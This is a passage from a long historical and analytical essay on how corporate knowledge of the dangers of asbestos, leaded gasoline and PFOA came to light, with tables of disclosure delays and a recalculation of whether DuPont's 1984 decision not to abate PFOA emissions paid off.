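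Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets*, a Reuters investigation, reports that Motley then found an evidence log in Newark, New Jersey. The log was an inventory of the documents and other exhibits in an injured worker's lawsuit. Another plaintiff's lawyer had filed it with the court, as the rules of the time required, and anyone could read it. Under later rules, it would not have been in the public file. Motley learned from the log what to ask for, and he filed a motion that forced Raybestos to hand over the papers.

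Motley took the papers to James Price, a South Carolina judge. In August 1978 Price ordered a new trial in a family's case against ten companies, which Motley had lost in April, because he thought the papers would probably have changed the verdict. He described them as evidence of "a conscious effort by the industry in the 1930s" to play down the danger, or arguably to suppress information about it, for fear of lawsuits. The companies appealed. According to *mesothelioma lawyers and mesothelioma* (2007), an anonymous blog post, the case then settled, so a new jury never saw the letters.

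Some accounts date the discovery to 1977, when the papers entered litigation, and others to 1978, when Motley found the log and spread the contents. According to the Third Circuit, the box stayed in the vault until 1969, when Simpson's son William, who also became president of the company, moved it to a closet in his office. In 1974 it went to the company's director of environmental affairs, who at some point told William Simpson that the papers were relevant to asbestos disease. In 1977 the company gave the papers to its lawyers because a plaintiff in a pending suit had demanded documents. This was probably the New Jersey suit, although the court does not name it.

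No protective order barred him from sharing the papers, and he gave copies to other plaintiffs' lawyers and to Henry Weinstein, a Los Angeles Times reporter who was with him in Newark. A House subcommittee had many of the documents by October. The industry was lobbying at the time for a bill that would have made the government pay some of the workers' claims. The bill never advanced. A former aide to George Miller, the congressman who used the papers in hearings, says they weakened the industry's case.

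### What doctors had already published

Very little of the basic medical knowledge about asbestos was secret. An English doctor named Cooke reported a case of asbestosis in 1924, in someone who had spent twenty years weaving asbestos. American doctors reported the disease in insulation workers as early as 1934. According to the Fifth Circuit, experts universally accepted the hazard by the mid-1930s. In 1938 the U.S. Public Health Service documented the risk in textile factories.

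Those reports gave no sense of how many insulation workers were ill. Selikoff and his colleagues examined 1,522 members of an insulators' union in the New York area and in 1965 reported signs of asbestosis in almost half of them. Among men with more than forty years in the trade, over 90 per cent had abnormal lungs. The team needed no company files, only workers who had been in the trade long enough for the disease to show. Their work on cancer had reached ordinary newspapers by October 1964, when Blakeslee (1964), in *Suspect Asbestos as a Cause of Cancer*, reported for the Associated Press that specialists linked asbestos to lung cancer and to another, very rare fatal cancer.

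So the defendants could argue that the letters revealed no hidden hazard. Simpson himself mentioned articles in British trade magazines, and a judge who kept the letters from a jury in 1986 said the matter would be different if the plaintiff only wanted to prove that the company knew the English literature. Tortini's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand* (2020), a legal blog post, complains that courts also ignore the military and industrial setting in which people worked with asbestos. The complaint has some merit, since the Navy could read the Public Health Service's report as easily as Johns-Manville could.

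But the people breathing the dust were not reading the medical literature. Borel testified that he knew the dust was bad for him. He and the other insulators used to discuss whether it could give them tuberculosis, and told one another that it "dissolves as it hits your lungs". A Johns-Manville worker also could not have learned from a medical library what the company doctor had seen on his X-ray.

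The defence also had trouble arguing both that the danger was in every medical library by 1935 and that the manufacturers discovered it only in 1964. Before the papers surfaced, plaintiffs could cite the journals to argue that the companies should have known about the danger. Motley told Richards that he could now prove what the companies actually knew.

Walter Threadgill, who had worked in a shipyard during the Second World War, died of mesothelioma. His family lost at trial in 1990 after the judge excluded the Sumner Simpson papers. The judge later explained that the jurors might have concluded that Johns-Manville had not known between 1942 and 1945 of any risk to shipyard workers. They might also have decided the case on other grounds, such as the medical evidence. The Third Circuit ordered a new trial in 1991, finding no sign that anyone had forged or altered the papers. Many other courts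 had already admitted them, but some judges were still excluding them thirteen years after Motley's visit to Newark.

### The two delays

Factory workers and insulation workers need separate calculations, because doctors and companies recognised the danger to them at different times.

| | Factory workers | Insulation workers |
|---|---|---|
| First internal danger sign | 1933, compensation claim at Raybestos | 1952, Smith's warning at Johns-Manville |
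| Hazard disclosure | 1924, Cooke's case report | 1934, American case reports |
| Knowledge disclosure | 1978, Simpson papers | 1978, Smith's testimony in the press |
| Delay to hazard disclosure | minus 9 years | minus 18 years |
| Delay to knowledge disclosure | 45 years | 26 years |

The figure of minus 18 years is a poor measure of what an insulator could have known. Using the newspaper reports of 1964 instead gives a delay of 12 years. The 45-year delay shortens to 43 years if the count starts from Simpson's letter, since a compensation claim is not much of a secret. The 26-year delay would be 24 years if outsiders could already read the transcript of Smith's testimony in 1976, when he gave it.

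Cancer may deserve its own column. Schepers (1995), who held Gardner's handwritten notes under a court order, concluded from them that most of the tumours Gardner found in mice in 1942 were malignant. Enterline, another researcher, disagreed with him about what the Saranac studies showed. If Schepers was right and Gardner told his sponsors, the companies had evidence of cancer 22 years before the newspapers did.

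### Verdicts, bankruptcies and trusts

Many workers were already ill by any of these dates, and the papers mostly affected who paid. In October 1978, lawyers for 5,000 West Coast shipyard workers cited them in a suit demanding $1 billion from 15 manufacturers. Plaintiffs also used them to seek punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation, as in *Gold v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp.* (1982), heard in a federal district court in New Jersey.

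Judges did not always allow it. The Record's *Judge rules out further damages in asbestos case* (1980) reports one judge's view that wrongs done to other workers in the 1930s and 1940s could not justify further damages for someone exposed in 1965. The judge who took charge of the federal asbestos cases in 1991 set aside demands for punitive damages and let only compensation claims go forward, according to Behrens (2017). Proof that a company had known of the danger was therefore less useful to plaintiffs in those courts.

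Scores of companies, including Johns-Manville and Raybestos, eventually declared bankruptcy. The trusts set up to compensate victims had paid out more than $30 billion by the time of the Reuters investigation. Claims Journal gives the Simpson papers much of the credit, perhaps too much, since Borel had made the companies liable five years before Motley's discovery and over 1,000 suits were pending within months of it. The papers made those suits easier to win. Raybestos reorganised itself in the 1980s and told its shareholders that the new structure should keep its asbestos liabilities away from any businesses it bought, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Schmoll v. Acands, Inc* (1988).

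## Leaded gasoline: independent science against industry-controlled research

The companies that put lead in gasoline had letters in their files as embarrassing as Sumner Simpson's, but almost no one outside the companies had read them by the time American refiners removed most of the lead. The companies relied less on hiding findings than on paying for nearly all the research. For about forty years, most of what doctors knew about lead in the general population came from one laboratory that the industry financed. That changed when scientists from other fields measured the lead themselves.

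On 9 December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM) in Dayton, Ohio, found that a little tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped engines from knocking. Knocking is a metallic rattle caused by fuel burning too fast, and it kept manufacturers from building more powerful engines. Blends of gasoline and alcohol also prevented knocking, but The Nation pointed out in a 2000 investigation that GM could patent the lead additive but not alcohol.

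In March 1922 Pierre du Pont, who was then running GM, wrote to his brother Irénée, the head of the chemical company DuPont, that tetraethyl lead was "very poisonous if absorbed through the skin". That December Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General, asked Pierre whether lead in exhaust might harm the public, since small daily doses build up in the body. Midgley replied that the question had received serious consideration, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect. Weeks later he cancelled several speaking engagements because lead had damaged his lungs. The fuel went on sale in February 1923.

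### Deaths at the plants

In *Ethyl*, Kovarik (2005) counts seven deaths between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924 among men making the additive at GM's plant in Dayton and DuPont's in New Jersey. Nobody outside the companies saw the connection. A local newspaper editor later said that DuPont suppressed news about its plant and that he printed only what he could learn from workers.

The deaths became front-page news in the last week of October 1924 because of a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, close to New York. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that of the 49 men who worked with the additive there, five died and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other signs of severe poisoning. Midgley told reporters that workers had ignored instructions, and he washed his hands in the additive to show how safe it was. He also admitted that two men had died in Dayton that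 April. A labour delegate said the following year that 11 men had died in total, while *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) puts the known deaths at 13 to 15.

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline. To reassure the public, GM was already paying the U.S. Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust, on condition that the Bureau gave the press no progress reports. In June 1924 GM gained the right to comment on the Bureau's manuscripts before publication, and two months later its new joint venture with Standard Oil, the Ethyl Corporation, gained the right to approve them. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case a reporter saw them.

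The Bureau published its preliminary findings the day after the fifth man died. It called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard doctor and the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate, as it would in a street.

### The conference of May 1925

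On 20 May 1925 Cumming brought industry, labour and public health specialists together in Washington. He told them that no federal law allowed his service to regulate the sale of the additive, even if it proved harmful. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records Hamilton's warning that lead is a slow, cumulative poison that seldom produces striking symptoms. She knew of no lead trade that had been made entirely safe. A factory could control its conditions, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" She asked the chemists to find a substitute, as English chemists had done in 1917 after a varnish for fighter planes killed 12 workers.

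Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that only proof, not fear, should stop it. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati whom GM had hired the year before, promised that the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline at once if anyone could show an actual hazard. Until then, he said, nobody should throw away such a useful product on the basis of opinion. The director of a New York hospital that had treated the poisoned refinery workers said the companies should instead withhold the fuel until someone had shown it was safe.

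Nriagu (1998), drawing on the historian Alan Loeb, explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* why Kehoe's rule suited Ethyl whether or not exhaust was harmful. If it was harmless, the company had lost nothing by selling the fuel, and if it was harmful, proof would take many years, during which the company would profit while the public bore the risk.

There was a reasonable case for the rule in 1925. No one had found a pedestrian with lead poisoning from exhaust, and a Pennsylvania health official pointed out that nobody could study filling-station workers if the stations stopped selling the fuel. But the rule made sense only if someone was looking for the harm and could recognise it. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed.

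Ethyl had suspended sales, on 5 May according to Nriagu, or at the end of the conference according to Rosner and Markowitz. Cumming appointed seven specialists to investigate at public expense. They examined 252 men, of whom 134 drove cars or worked in garages that used leaded fuel, 57 did similar work with ordinary fuel, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. The specialists could learn little about slow poisoning because the fuel had been on sale for less than three years, and they examined no children.

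In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer use might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for more research. Its estimate of how much lead the public would breathe relied on an Ethyl test that seemed to show 70 per cent of the lead staying in the engine. Kovarik calls this a deliberate miscalculation, but he infers the intent from what the company's chemist must have known and cites no admission.

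Newspapers took the report to mean that leaded gasoline was safe, and sales resumed that June. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay for further studies, and did not continue the research.

### Why Kehoe found lead everywhere

Kehoe became medical director of Ethyl and head of a Cincinnati laboratory that the industry built, equipped and largely funded. The University of Cincinnati paid him a dollar a year. He described the laboratory as "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead, which was nearly true. The tobacco companies also financed research, but they never funded so large a share of the work on their subject.

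Researchers whose findings differed from the industry's could come under pressure from it. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, industry officials offered him research money and threatened to sue when he turned it down.

Kehoe taught that lead occurs naturally in the human body, that the body excretes as much as it absorbs, and that lead does no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. To support the first claim, he needed to measure people who had not been exposed to industrial lead. He chose workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle the additive, found lead in their blood and concluded that it was normal.

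When critics objected that these men worked in a contaminated plant, Kehoe went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers too. But his own measurements showed lead in the pottery they used for cooking and eating. Lead in his laboratory's reagents and air also raised every reading. Without an uncontaminated group for comparison, he could show only that lead was common, but he concluded that it was natural. As late as 1960, his *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease* called its presence in human tissue "inevitable".

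His evidence that the body excretes the lead it absorbs had a similar gap. He compared the lead in his subjects' food with the lead in their excreta but did not measure the lead they inhaled, although some of them apparently smoked.

### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, encountered the problem of lead contamination while trying to measure the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the mixture of lead isotopes in a meteorite shows how old it is. The samples contained only millionths of a gram of lead, and Patterson found that lead from the air, the water and even his own hair was spoiling his results. He began filtering the air, purifying his chemicals and making his staff wear gowns and masks. These precautions also made it possible to measure how much industrial lead had got into other materials.

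He and his colleagues studied seawater because it mixes lead from many lands. Deep water has long been out of contact with the surface, so its lead level is still close to the old one. The upper layers contained about five times more lead than was natural.

The natural level of lead in the human body was harder to estimate, because no uncontaminated people were available. In *Lead Pollution*, an essay from about 1968, Patterson describes how he estimated it from calcium, which living things absorb in preference to heavier metals. Soil contains about 2,000 times as much calcium as lead. He calculated from the way plants and animals filter out barium, a similar metal, that this ratio should rise to about 12,000 in uncontaminated plants and 500,000 in uncontaminated mammals. An adult has roughly a kilogram of calcium, so an uncontaminated adult would have about 2 milligrams of lead, whereas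 the average American had several hundred.

Patterson published the argument in 1965 in the *Archives of Environmental Health*. He put natural blood lead below 1 microgram per decilitre and the American average at 25. That average was safe by Kehoe's standard, at less than a third of the poisoning threshold, but Patterson argued that it was at least 25 times the natural amount and that the average American was probably suffering "severe chronic lead insult". He thought damage increased steadily with the dose and that doctors were seeing only the extreme cases.

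Patterson extrapolated the natural level, and his paper did not show that anyone with average blood lead was ill. Kehoe, one of the reviewers, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument.

Later measurements supported Patterson. He and two colleagues measured lead in the annual layers of snow in northern Greenland and found that it was already 25 times its natural level at the start of the Industrial Revolution. It rose to 150 times the natural level over the next two centuries, then tripled in the two decades after about 1940. The early rise cannot have come from cars. Patterson noted that the lead in city air rose and fell with traffic, and that the air contained less than a hundredth of the vanadium he would expect if coal smoke were an important source of the lead.

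### The industry's response

According to Needleman, visitors from Ethyl offered Patterson research money in return for favourable results. He answered with a lecture predicting that science would shut their business down. He then lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service, and trustees of his institute tried to have him dismissed. Some of this account rests on a letter Patterson wrote in 1992, but he had already complained in the essay of about 1968 that the American Petroleum Institute had cancelled its support. Polling was also part of the industry's response, and the Lead Industries Association's *Survey on Public Knowledge and Attitudes on Lead* (1967) told members that pollsters had asked people whether they thought lead was harmful, using a sample designed not to stir up undue interest.

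In June 1966 Kehoe and Patterson testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive" and that there was no evidence of danger to the public. Patterson said health agencies should never have worked with the industry to judge the hazard. He cited a 1965 report on the air of three cities, which found no cause for alarm. Kehoe, federal and California officials, and manufacturers had written it together. Patterson persuaded California's governor to have the state's officials reexamine the findings, and in 1967 they reversed their conclusion using the same data.

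Patterson's opponents kept some of their influence. When the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a study of airborne lead in 1970, the National Research Council left Patterson off its panel and made Kehoe a consultant. A DuPont scientist wrote the section on lead additives.

### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Patterson had shown that people carried far more lead than was natural. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, investigated whether this lead was affecting children who seemed well. Blood mainly shows recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so he and his colleagues collected baby teeth from about 2,500 primary-school children.

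In their best-known paper, published in 1979, they compared 58 children who had high lead levels in their teeth with 100 who had low levels. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on an intelligence test, and parents' education and other background factors did not explain the gap. Teachers also rated classroom behaviour worse at each higher level of lead. A study of this kind can't exclude every other cause, but researchers in other countries found similar results.

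In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data. An EPA advisory panel eventually dismissed the charge. A federal misconduct inquiry followed in 1991, and Kovarik reports that a law firm representing Ethyl had suggested it. The inquiry also cleared him. Needleman said afterwards that he worried about the effect on younger scientists considering research on a commercial product.

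### Phase-out and harm

Lead left American gasoline only partly because of health research. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants, and GM planned to achieve them with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. In 1973 the EPA told refiners to reduce lead from an average of 2.2 grams per gallon to 0.5 by 1979. Ethyl sued and won before a panel of appeals judges. In 1976 the full court reversed the decision and ended Kehoe's rule after 51 years, holding that the agency could act as a precaution without proof of actual harm.

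The phase-out had already begun when Needleman's paper appeared in 1979, but some of the sharpest cuts came after the paper. The limit fell to 0.1 grams in January 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Between the mid-1970s and 1996, average blood lead in young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre to 3.6.

By then leaded gasoline had reached nearly everyone. The Nation estimated that 68 million young American children had toxic exposures from it between 1927 and 1987. Using a stricter standard, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had had harmful blood lead levels in early childhood, and that lead had lowered IQ by an average of 2.6 points across the population. They inferred the IQ losses from blood surveys and records of gasoline use, and did not test the people themselves.

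### The delays

The delay has to be calculated separately for plant workers and the general public, because the danger of handling the additive became news decades before anyone had good measurements of the effects of its exhaust.

| | Plant workers | General public |
|---|---|---|
| First internal danger sign | 1922, Pierre du Pont's letter | 1922, Surgeon General's query |
| Hazard disclosure | 1924, newspaper reports | 1965, Patterson's paper |
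| Knowledge disclosure | 1924, Midgley's admission | 1985, Rosner and Markowitz |
| Delay to hazard disclosure | 2 years | 43 years |
| Delay to knowledge disclosure | 2 years | 63 years |

The 43-year delay falls to 3 years if Hamilton's and Henderson's warnings in 1925 count as disclosure. They were right, but they had no measurements from the street, and the government's committee then found no grounds for a ban. The 63-year figure is also debatable, because Henderson told the conference that the companies had asked him to investigate in March 1922 and had dropped the matter when he and others insisted on running the investigation as they saw fit. His statement was in the published transcript, but by the 1970s people had forgotten it, and even the lawyers fighting over the EPA's rules knew nothing of the earlier controversy.

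Patterson and Needleman could study snow, seawater and children's teeth without a subpoena or leaked memo because the companies did not control them. But the work required techniques that hardly anyone had in 1925 and funding that would continue even if the industry objected. Their method also worked best once lead had spread almost everywhere, so it could not have warned people before they were exposed.

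The companies' internal conduct took longer to uncover. Rosner and Markowitz worked mainly from government archives, where they found the Bureau of Mines contracts. They also discovered that Emery Hayhurst, a secret consultant to Ethyl, had written an unsigned 1925 editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that declared leaded gasoline completely safe for the public. In *Manipulating Science Manipulating Us*, Rosner (2026) recalls that the journal later published an editorial that amounted to an apology. Rosner also testifies for plaintiffs in lead cases, but other historians can check the letters.

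Du Pont's 1922 letter appeared in The Nation's investigation 78 years after he wrote it. Kovarik also used company papers, including a confidential DuPont history from 1936, which he found among the records of an antitrust suit. According to this history, GM, DuPont and Standard Oil already knew the additive was extremely hazardous before the deaths of October 1924. In August 1924 Irénée du Pont read a report on the additive by the companies' own medical committee and wrote that he was "not disturbed by the severity of the findings". That report is still missing, and it was not in GM's public archive when The Nation looked for it.

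## PFAS: how a farmer's lawsuit opened DuPont's files

The record of what DuPont knew is much fuller for Teflon, a later product, than for leaded gasoline, because in 2000 a cattle farmer's lawyer forced the company to hand over more than 110,000 pages of documents. They concerned PFOA, a chemical DuPont used to make Teflon, and some were half a century old.

PFOA is one of the PFAS, a family of more than 12,000 synthetic chemicals with very strong bonds between carbon and fluorine. DuPont called it C8, after its eight carbon atoms. The manufacturer 3M invented it in the late 1940s, and DuPont began buying it in 1951 for its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, which used it to keep Teflon from clumping during production. Its strong bonds keep PFOA from breaking down in the environment, and the human body takes about four years to clear half of it from the blood. By 2003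 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the Ohio River, the air and landfills.

### What DuPont and 3M learned

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses these files to trace what DuPont learned and when. By the early 1960s the company's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 its doctor at Parkersburg noticed raised liver enzymes in workers' blood. A year later DuPont's laboratory reported that PFOA had killed dogs, and by the end of the decade the company knew that the chemical built up in the body.

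3M knew at least as much as DuPont. Both companies had known since 1976 that PFOA was in American blood banks, according to Rich's (2016) New York Times account of the lawsuit. In 1978, 3M stopped an experiment with PFOS, a closely related chemical, after 20 days because every exposed monkey had died. In March 1981, it told DuPont that PFOA had caused birth defects in rats. An EPA exhibit list from the later case against DuPont shows that 3M also notified the agency.

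DuPont moved its female workers away from PFOA and began testing pregnant employees and their babies. Two of the seven babies had defects of the eyes or nostrils, and umbilical cord blood showed that PFOA crosses the human placenta. In March 1982 DuPont wrote to the EPA about PFOA crossing the placenta in rats but did not mention the women.

The birth defects may have been a false alarm. McKusick (1982) told a DuPont colleague in *Meeting with 3M on C-8 (FC-143)* that 3M had since run two studies, on rats and rabbits, with negative results. Thirty years later, Ward (2012) reported in *Special Panel Links C8 To Kidney, Testicular Cancer* that independent scientists had found no link between PFOA and birth defects in the communities near the plant. Seven births could not have settled the question, but they were a good reason to tell the regulator and look further. Instead, Raines (October 1983)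 assured DuPont managers in *C-8 Environmental Status* that there were "no known medical problems" from exposure.

### The meeting of May 1984

DuPont employees had quietly been collecting tap water from homes and public fountains near the plant. On 21 May 1984 the company learned that PFOA was in the water systems of Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, Ohio. The next day at least eleven officials, by the count of the environmental campaign group EWG, met at headquarters in Wilmington. Shapira and Zingales write that the water results prompted the meeting. But Schmid (1984), in *C-8 Meeting Summary*, described the results as new information that the managers still needed to discuss.

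Schmid reported a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels. He said the decision would depend on "corporate image, and corporate liability", and that only additional liability mattered, because "we are already liable for the past 32 years of operation". An incinerator for the exhaust from the Teflon dryers would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Schmid thought this cost was unattractive for the Teflon business but small for DuPont as a whole. He expected the legal and medical departments to want PFOA eliminated, and the product group to reply that it could not afford to eliminate it.

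According to Shapira and Zingales, the managers chose to continue without abatement and then more than doubled production. Schmid recorded no vote, and he predicted that DuPont would eventually find a way to end its emissions without hurting the business. The company was also planning to replace PFOA in one process to reduce what went into the river. But nobody built the incinerator, and Schmid expected the next expansion to raise air emissions from 16,000 to 25,200 pounds a year.

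DuPont kept quiet as evidence of PFOA's dangers grew. In 1988 it learned that PFOA caused cancer in animals. In 1991 it set a safety limit of one part per billion for drinking water and found three times that level in one local district's water. It did not tell the residents, and it switched to a laboratory whose method gave lower readings. That year its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

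The concealment was deliberate, at least from 1991. DuPont told Rich that it had volunteered health information over the years, but when he asked for evidence it produced only two letters to state agencies, both citing studies that cast doubt on the risk. Shapira and Zingales found real uncertainty about the effects and a series of decisions not to reduce it, but they do not claim that senior managers consciously decided to harm anyone.

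### Wilbur Tennant's cattle

In the early 1980s Jim Tennant, a labourer at the plant, sold DuPont 66 acres of his family's farm for a landfill. By 1990 the company had dumped 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA there. It found an extraordinarily high concentration of PFOA in the creek that ran from the landfill to the remaining pastures, but did not tell the family. Jim's brother Wilbur watched his cows develop lesions and malformed hooves, and filmed them as they died. Lawyers, vets and journalists in Parkersburg would not help him.

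In 1998 Tennant telephoned Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer who defended chemical companies and whose grandmother had been friendly with the Tennants' neighbours. Bilott sued DuPont in the summer of 1999. DuPont and the EPA then commissioned a report from six vets, with each choosing three. The vets blamed the cattle deaths on poor nutrition and care. For that report, DuPont did not disclose what it had found in the creek.

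Bilott asked for everything DuPont had on the landfill and found nothing that explained the deaths. He had not asked about PFOA because he had never heard of it. In 2000 his team came across one passing reference to it. The lawyers then learned that 3M had just withdrawn a similar compound from the market, according to Type Investigations, a non-profit newsroom. Bilott asked for all of DuPont's papers on PFOA. DuPont refused, and that autumn a judge ordered it to hand them over. Bilott spent months on his office floor putting the pages in chronological order.

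DuPont settled with the Tennants in 2001 for an undisclosed sum. Bilott had already drafted a brief of more than 900 pages for regulators, and on 6 March he sent it to the EPA, the U.S. attorney general and others. DuPont asked a federal court for a gag order to stop him from giving the government what he had learned in discovery, but the court refused. If it had granted the order, the Tennants' settlement might have kept the documents private indefinitely.

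### The EPA's case against DuPont

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 2004 the agency accused DuPont of breaking this rule by withholding the 1981 blood results and information about the contamination of tap water. It also accused the company of failing to provide "known toxicological information" about PFOA that the EPA had requested in May 1997, because DuPont's reply left out the blood results.

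Nakayama (2005), in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure*, explained why the agency settled. Penalties accrued daily, so DuPont could in theory have owed $183.8 million for withholding the blood results from June 1981 to March 2001. But a judge might have counted only the five years before the complaint, which would have cut the maximum to $16.6 million. DuPont was also ready to argue that the human data merely confirmed similar animal results it had already submitted.

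The December 2005 settlement covered eight alleged violations. DuPont admitted no liability, paid $10.25 million and committed another $6.25 million to environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the payment its largest civil administrative penalty under any federal environmental law. Rich calculates that the total was less than 2 per cent of DuPont's profits from PFOA that year. The long concealment had helped DuPont, because the company could argue that the time limit had passed for much of the violation.

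### Seventy thousand blood samples

In October 2000 the Lubeck water district had written to its customers that their water contained low concentrations of PFOA and that this was not a health risk. DuPont had reviewed drafts of the letter. The letter baffled Joe Kiger, a local teacher, who spent months telephoning officials until an EPA scientist sent him information about the Tennant suit. Kiger became the lead plaintiff in a class action that Bilott filed in August 2001 for people in six water districts.

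Nobody could yet prove that PFOA in drinking water made people ill, so Bilott sued in West Virginia's state courts, which had recently begun to let people claim the cost of medical checks after toxic exposure, even if they were still well. His side obtained emails that Bernard Reilly, one of DuPont's lawyers, had written to his son from a company account. Reilly wrote that DuPont "should have checked this out years ago and taken steps to remedy".

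DuPont settled in 2004. It agreed to filter the water, pay $70 million in cash and fund a study by three epidemiologists whom both sides had approved. The class's lawyers made each person's share of the cash depend on a medical examination, and almost 70,000 people gave blood in return for a $400 cheque. If the scientists found a "probable link" between PFOA and a disease, class members with that disease could sue, and DuPont could not dispute that PFOA can cause it. If they found none, the class lost the right to bring such suits.

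A probable link meant that class members were more likely than not to be at increased risk because of PFOA in their drinking water (Medical Panel, 2013). Between December 2011 and October 2012, the scientists announced probable links to kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. Little Hocking, which had the highest exposure, had eight cases of testicular cancer, about five times the expected number. David Savitz, one of the three scientists, warned that later research might overturn some of the links and add others.

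By then about 3,500 members of the class had one of the linked diseases, though some would have fallen ill anyway. DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013. After losing several trials, it settled the members' suits in 2017 for $670.7 million.

### How long it took

The danger of the chemical and its presence in tap water became public at different times.

| | PFOA is toxic | PFOA is in tap water |
|---|---|---|
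| First internal danger sign | 1961, enlarged livers in animals | 1984, samples from two districts |
| Hazard disclosure | 1980s, animal studies in journals | 2000, Lubeck letter |
| Knowledge disclosure | 2001, Bilott's brief | 2001, Bilott's brief |
| Delay to hazard disclosure | 19 to 28 years | 16 years |
| Delay to knowledge disclosure | 40 years | 17 years |

Few people in Lubeck would have read a toxicology journal, and the 2000 letter told them not to worry. Good evidence that the water could make people ill came only in December 2011, 50 years after the first animal results and 27 years after DuPont found PFOA in the tap water.

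### Whether polluting paid

Shapira and Zingales calculate whether DuPont's 1984 choice was profitable for its shareholders. For them, abatement was worthwhile only if it cost less than the sanctions multiplied by the chance of incurring them. Shapira and Zingales put the abatement at $18.8 million and the sanctions at about $100 million, both in 1984 value, so polluting was cheaper if the chance of sanctions was below 19 per cent. They estimate the damage to local people's health at $369 million or more, so abatement was clearly worthwhile for society.

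The result depends heavily on discounting, which converts a future payment into the sum that would grow to that amount if invested today. Shapira and Zingales use 9.8 per cent, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984. At that rate, a dollar due in 2005 was worth 14 cents in 1984, and a dollar due in 2017 was worth less than 5 cents. Discounting each payment from its date gives nearly their total.

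| Year | Payment | Amount | 1984 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| 2005 | Class settlement | $107 million | $15.0 million |
| 2005 | Health study and monitoring | $350 million | $49.1 million |
| 2005 | EPA settlement | $16.5 million | $2.3 million |
| 2017 | Injury suits | $670 million | $30.6 million |
| | Total | $1,144 million | $97 million |

Half of the total is the $350 million, which seems to include money already counted in the row above it. Type Investigations puts the whole class settlement at up to $343 million, including $235 million for medical monitoring if the scientists found a link. The remaining $108 million matches the initial cost given in *DuPont Shareholders Know More*, a briefing on the company's liabilities. If we count the overlap once and date the monitoring money to 2012, the sanctions fall to $65 million.

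The $18.8 million abatement figure also needs adjusting, because it is roughly the cost of running the incinerator forever. Running it only until DuPont gave up PFOA in 2013 would have cost $15.2 million, which makes the break-even chance 23 per cent.

The next table repeats this corrected calculation at other discount rates. The incinerator's running costs would have risen with prices, so their discount rate is 4.2 percentage points lower, which is the inflation people expected in 1984.

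| Discount rate | Incinerator | Sanctions | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $26.8 million | $238 million | 11% |
| 7% | $20.7 million | $137 million | 15% |
| 9.8% | $15.2 million | $65 million | 23% |
| 13.5% | $10.9 million | $26 million | 43% |
| 17.1% | $8.5 million | $11 million | 77% |

The ten-year government rate on the day of the meeting was 13.5 per cent, arguably a better guide for payments decades away. Shapira and Zingales apply 17.1 per cent to the profits from Teflon. A manager who discounted lawsuits at that rate would have kept polluting unless he was more than three-quarters sure of being caught. Shapira and Zingales also write that $1 billion in 2017 was equivalent to $100 million in 1984, but this implies a rate of about 7 per cent. At 9.8 per cent, the 1984 equivalent was $46 million.

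Their count stops in 2017, but the claims have continued. In May 2025, 3M announced a settlement of New Jersey's PFAS claims, though DuPont does not owe that money. Each additional $1 billion that DuPont paid in 2025 would add only $22 million in 1984 value. The first additional billion would lower the break-even chance from 23 per cent to between 17 and 18 per cent.

A larger problem is that the incinerator would have treated only exhaust air, not the sludge that reached the Tennants' creek, and DuPont was already liable for past pollution. If the incinerator had prevented half the sanctions, the break-even chance would double to 47 per cent. However, the calculation also leaves out any damage to DuPont's reputation, which would lower that chance.

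### Four strokes of luck

Shapira and Zingales cannot know what chance of being caught the managers had in mind, but they doubt that it was as high as 19 per cent. They point out that the EPA's 1991 amnesty for unreported risks drew thousands of reports, a sign of how little the agency had been catching. They also list four events that nobody would have predicted in 1984:

- The plaintiffs had a lawyer who knew the chemical industry from the inside and whose firm could pay him for years of litigation.
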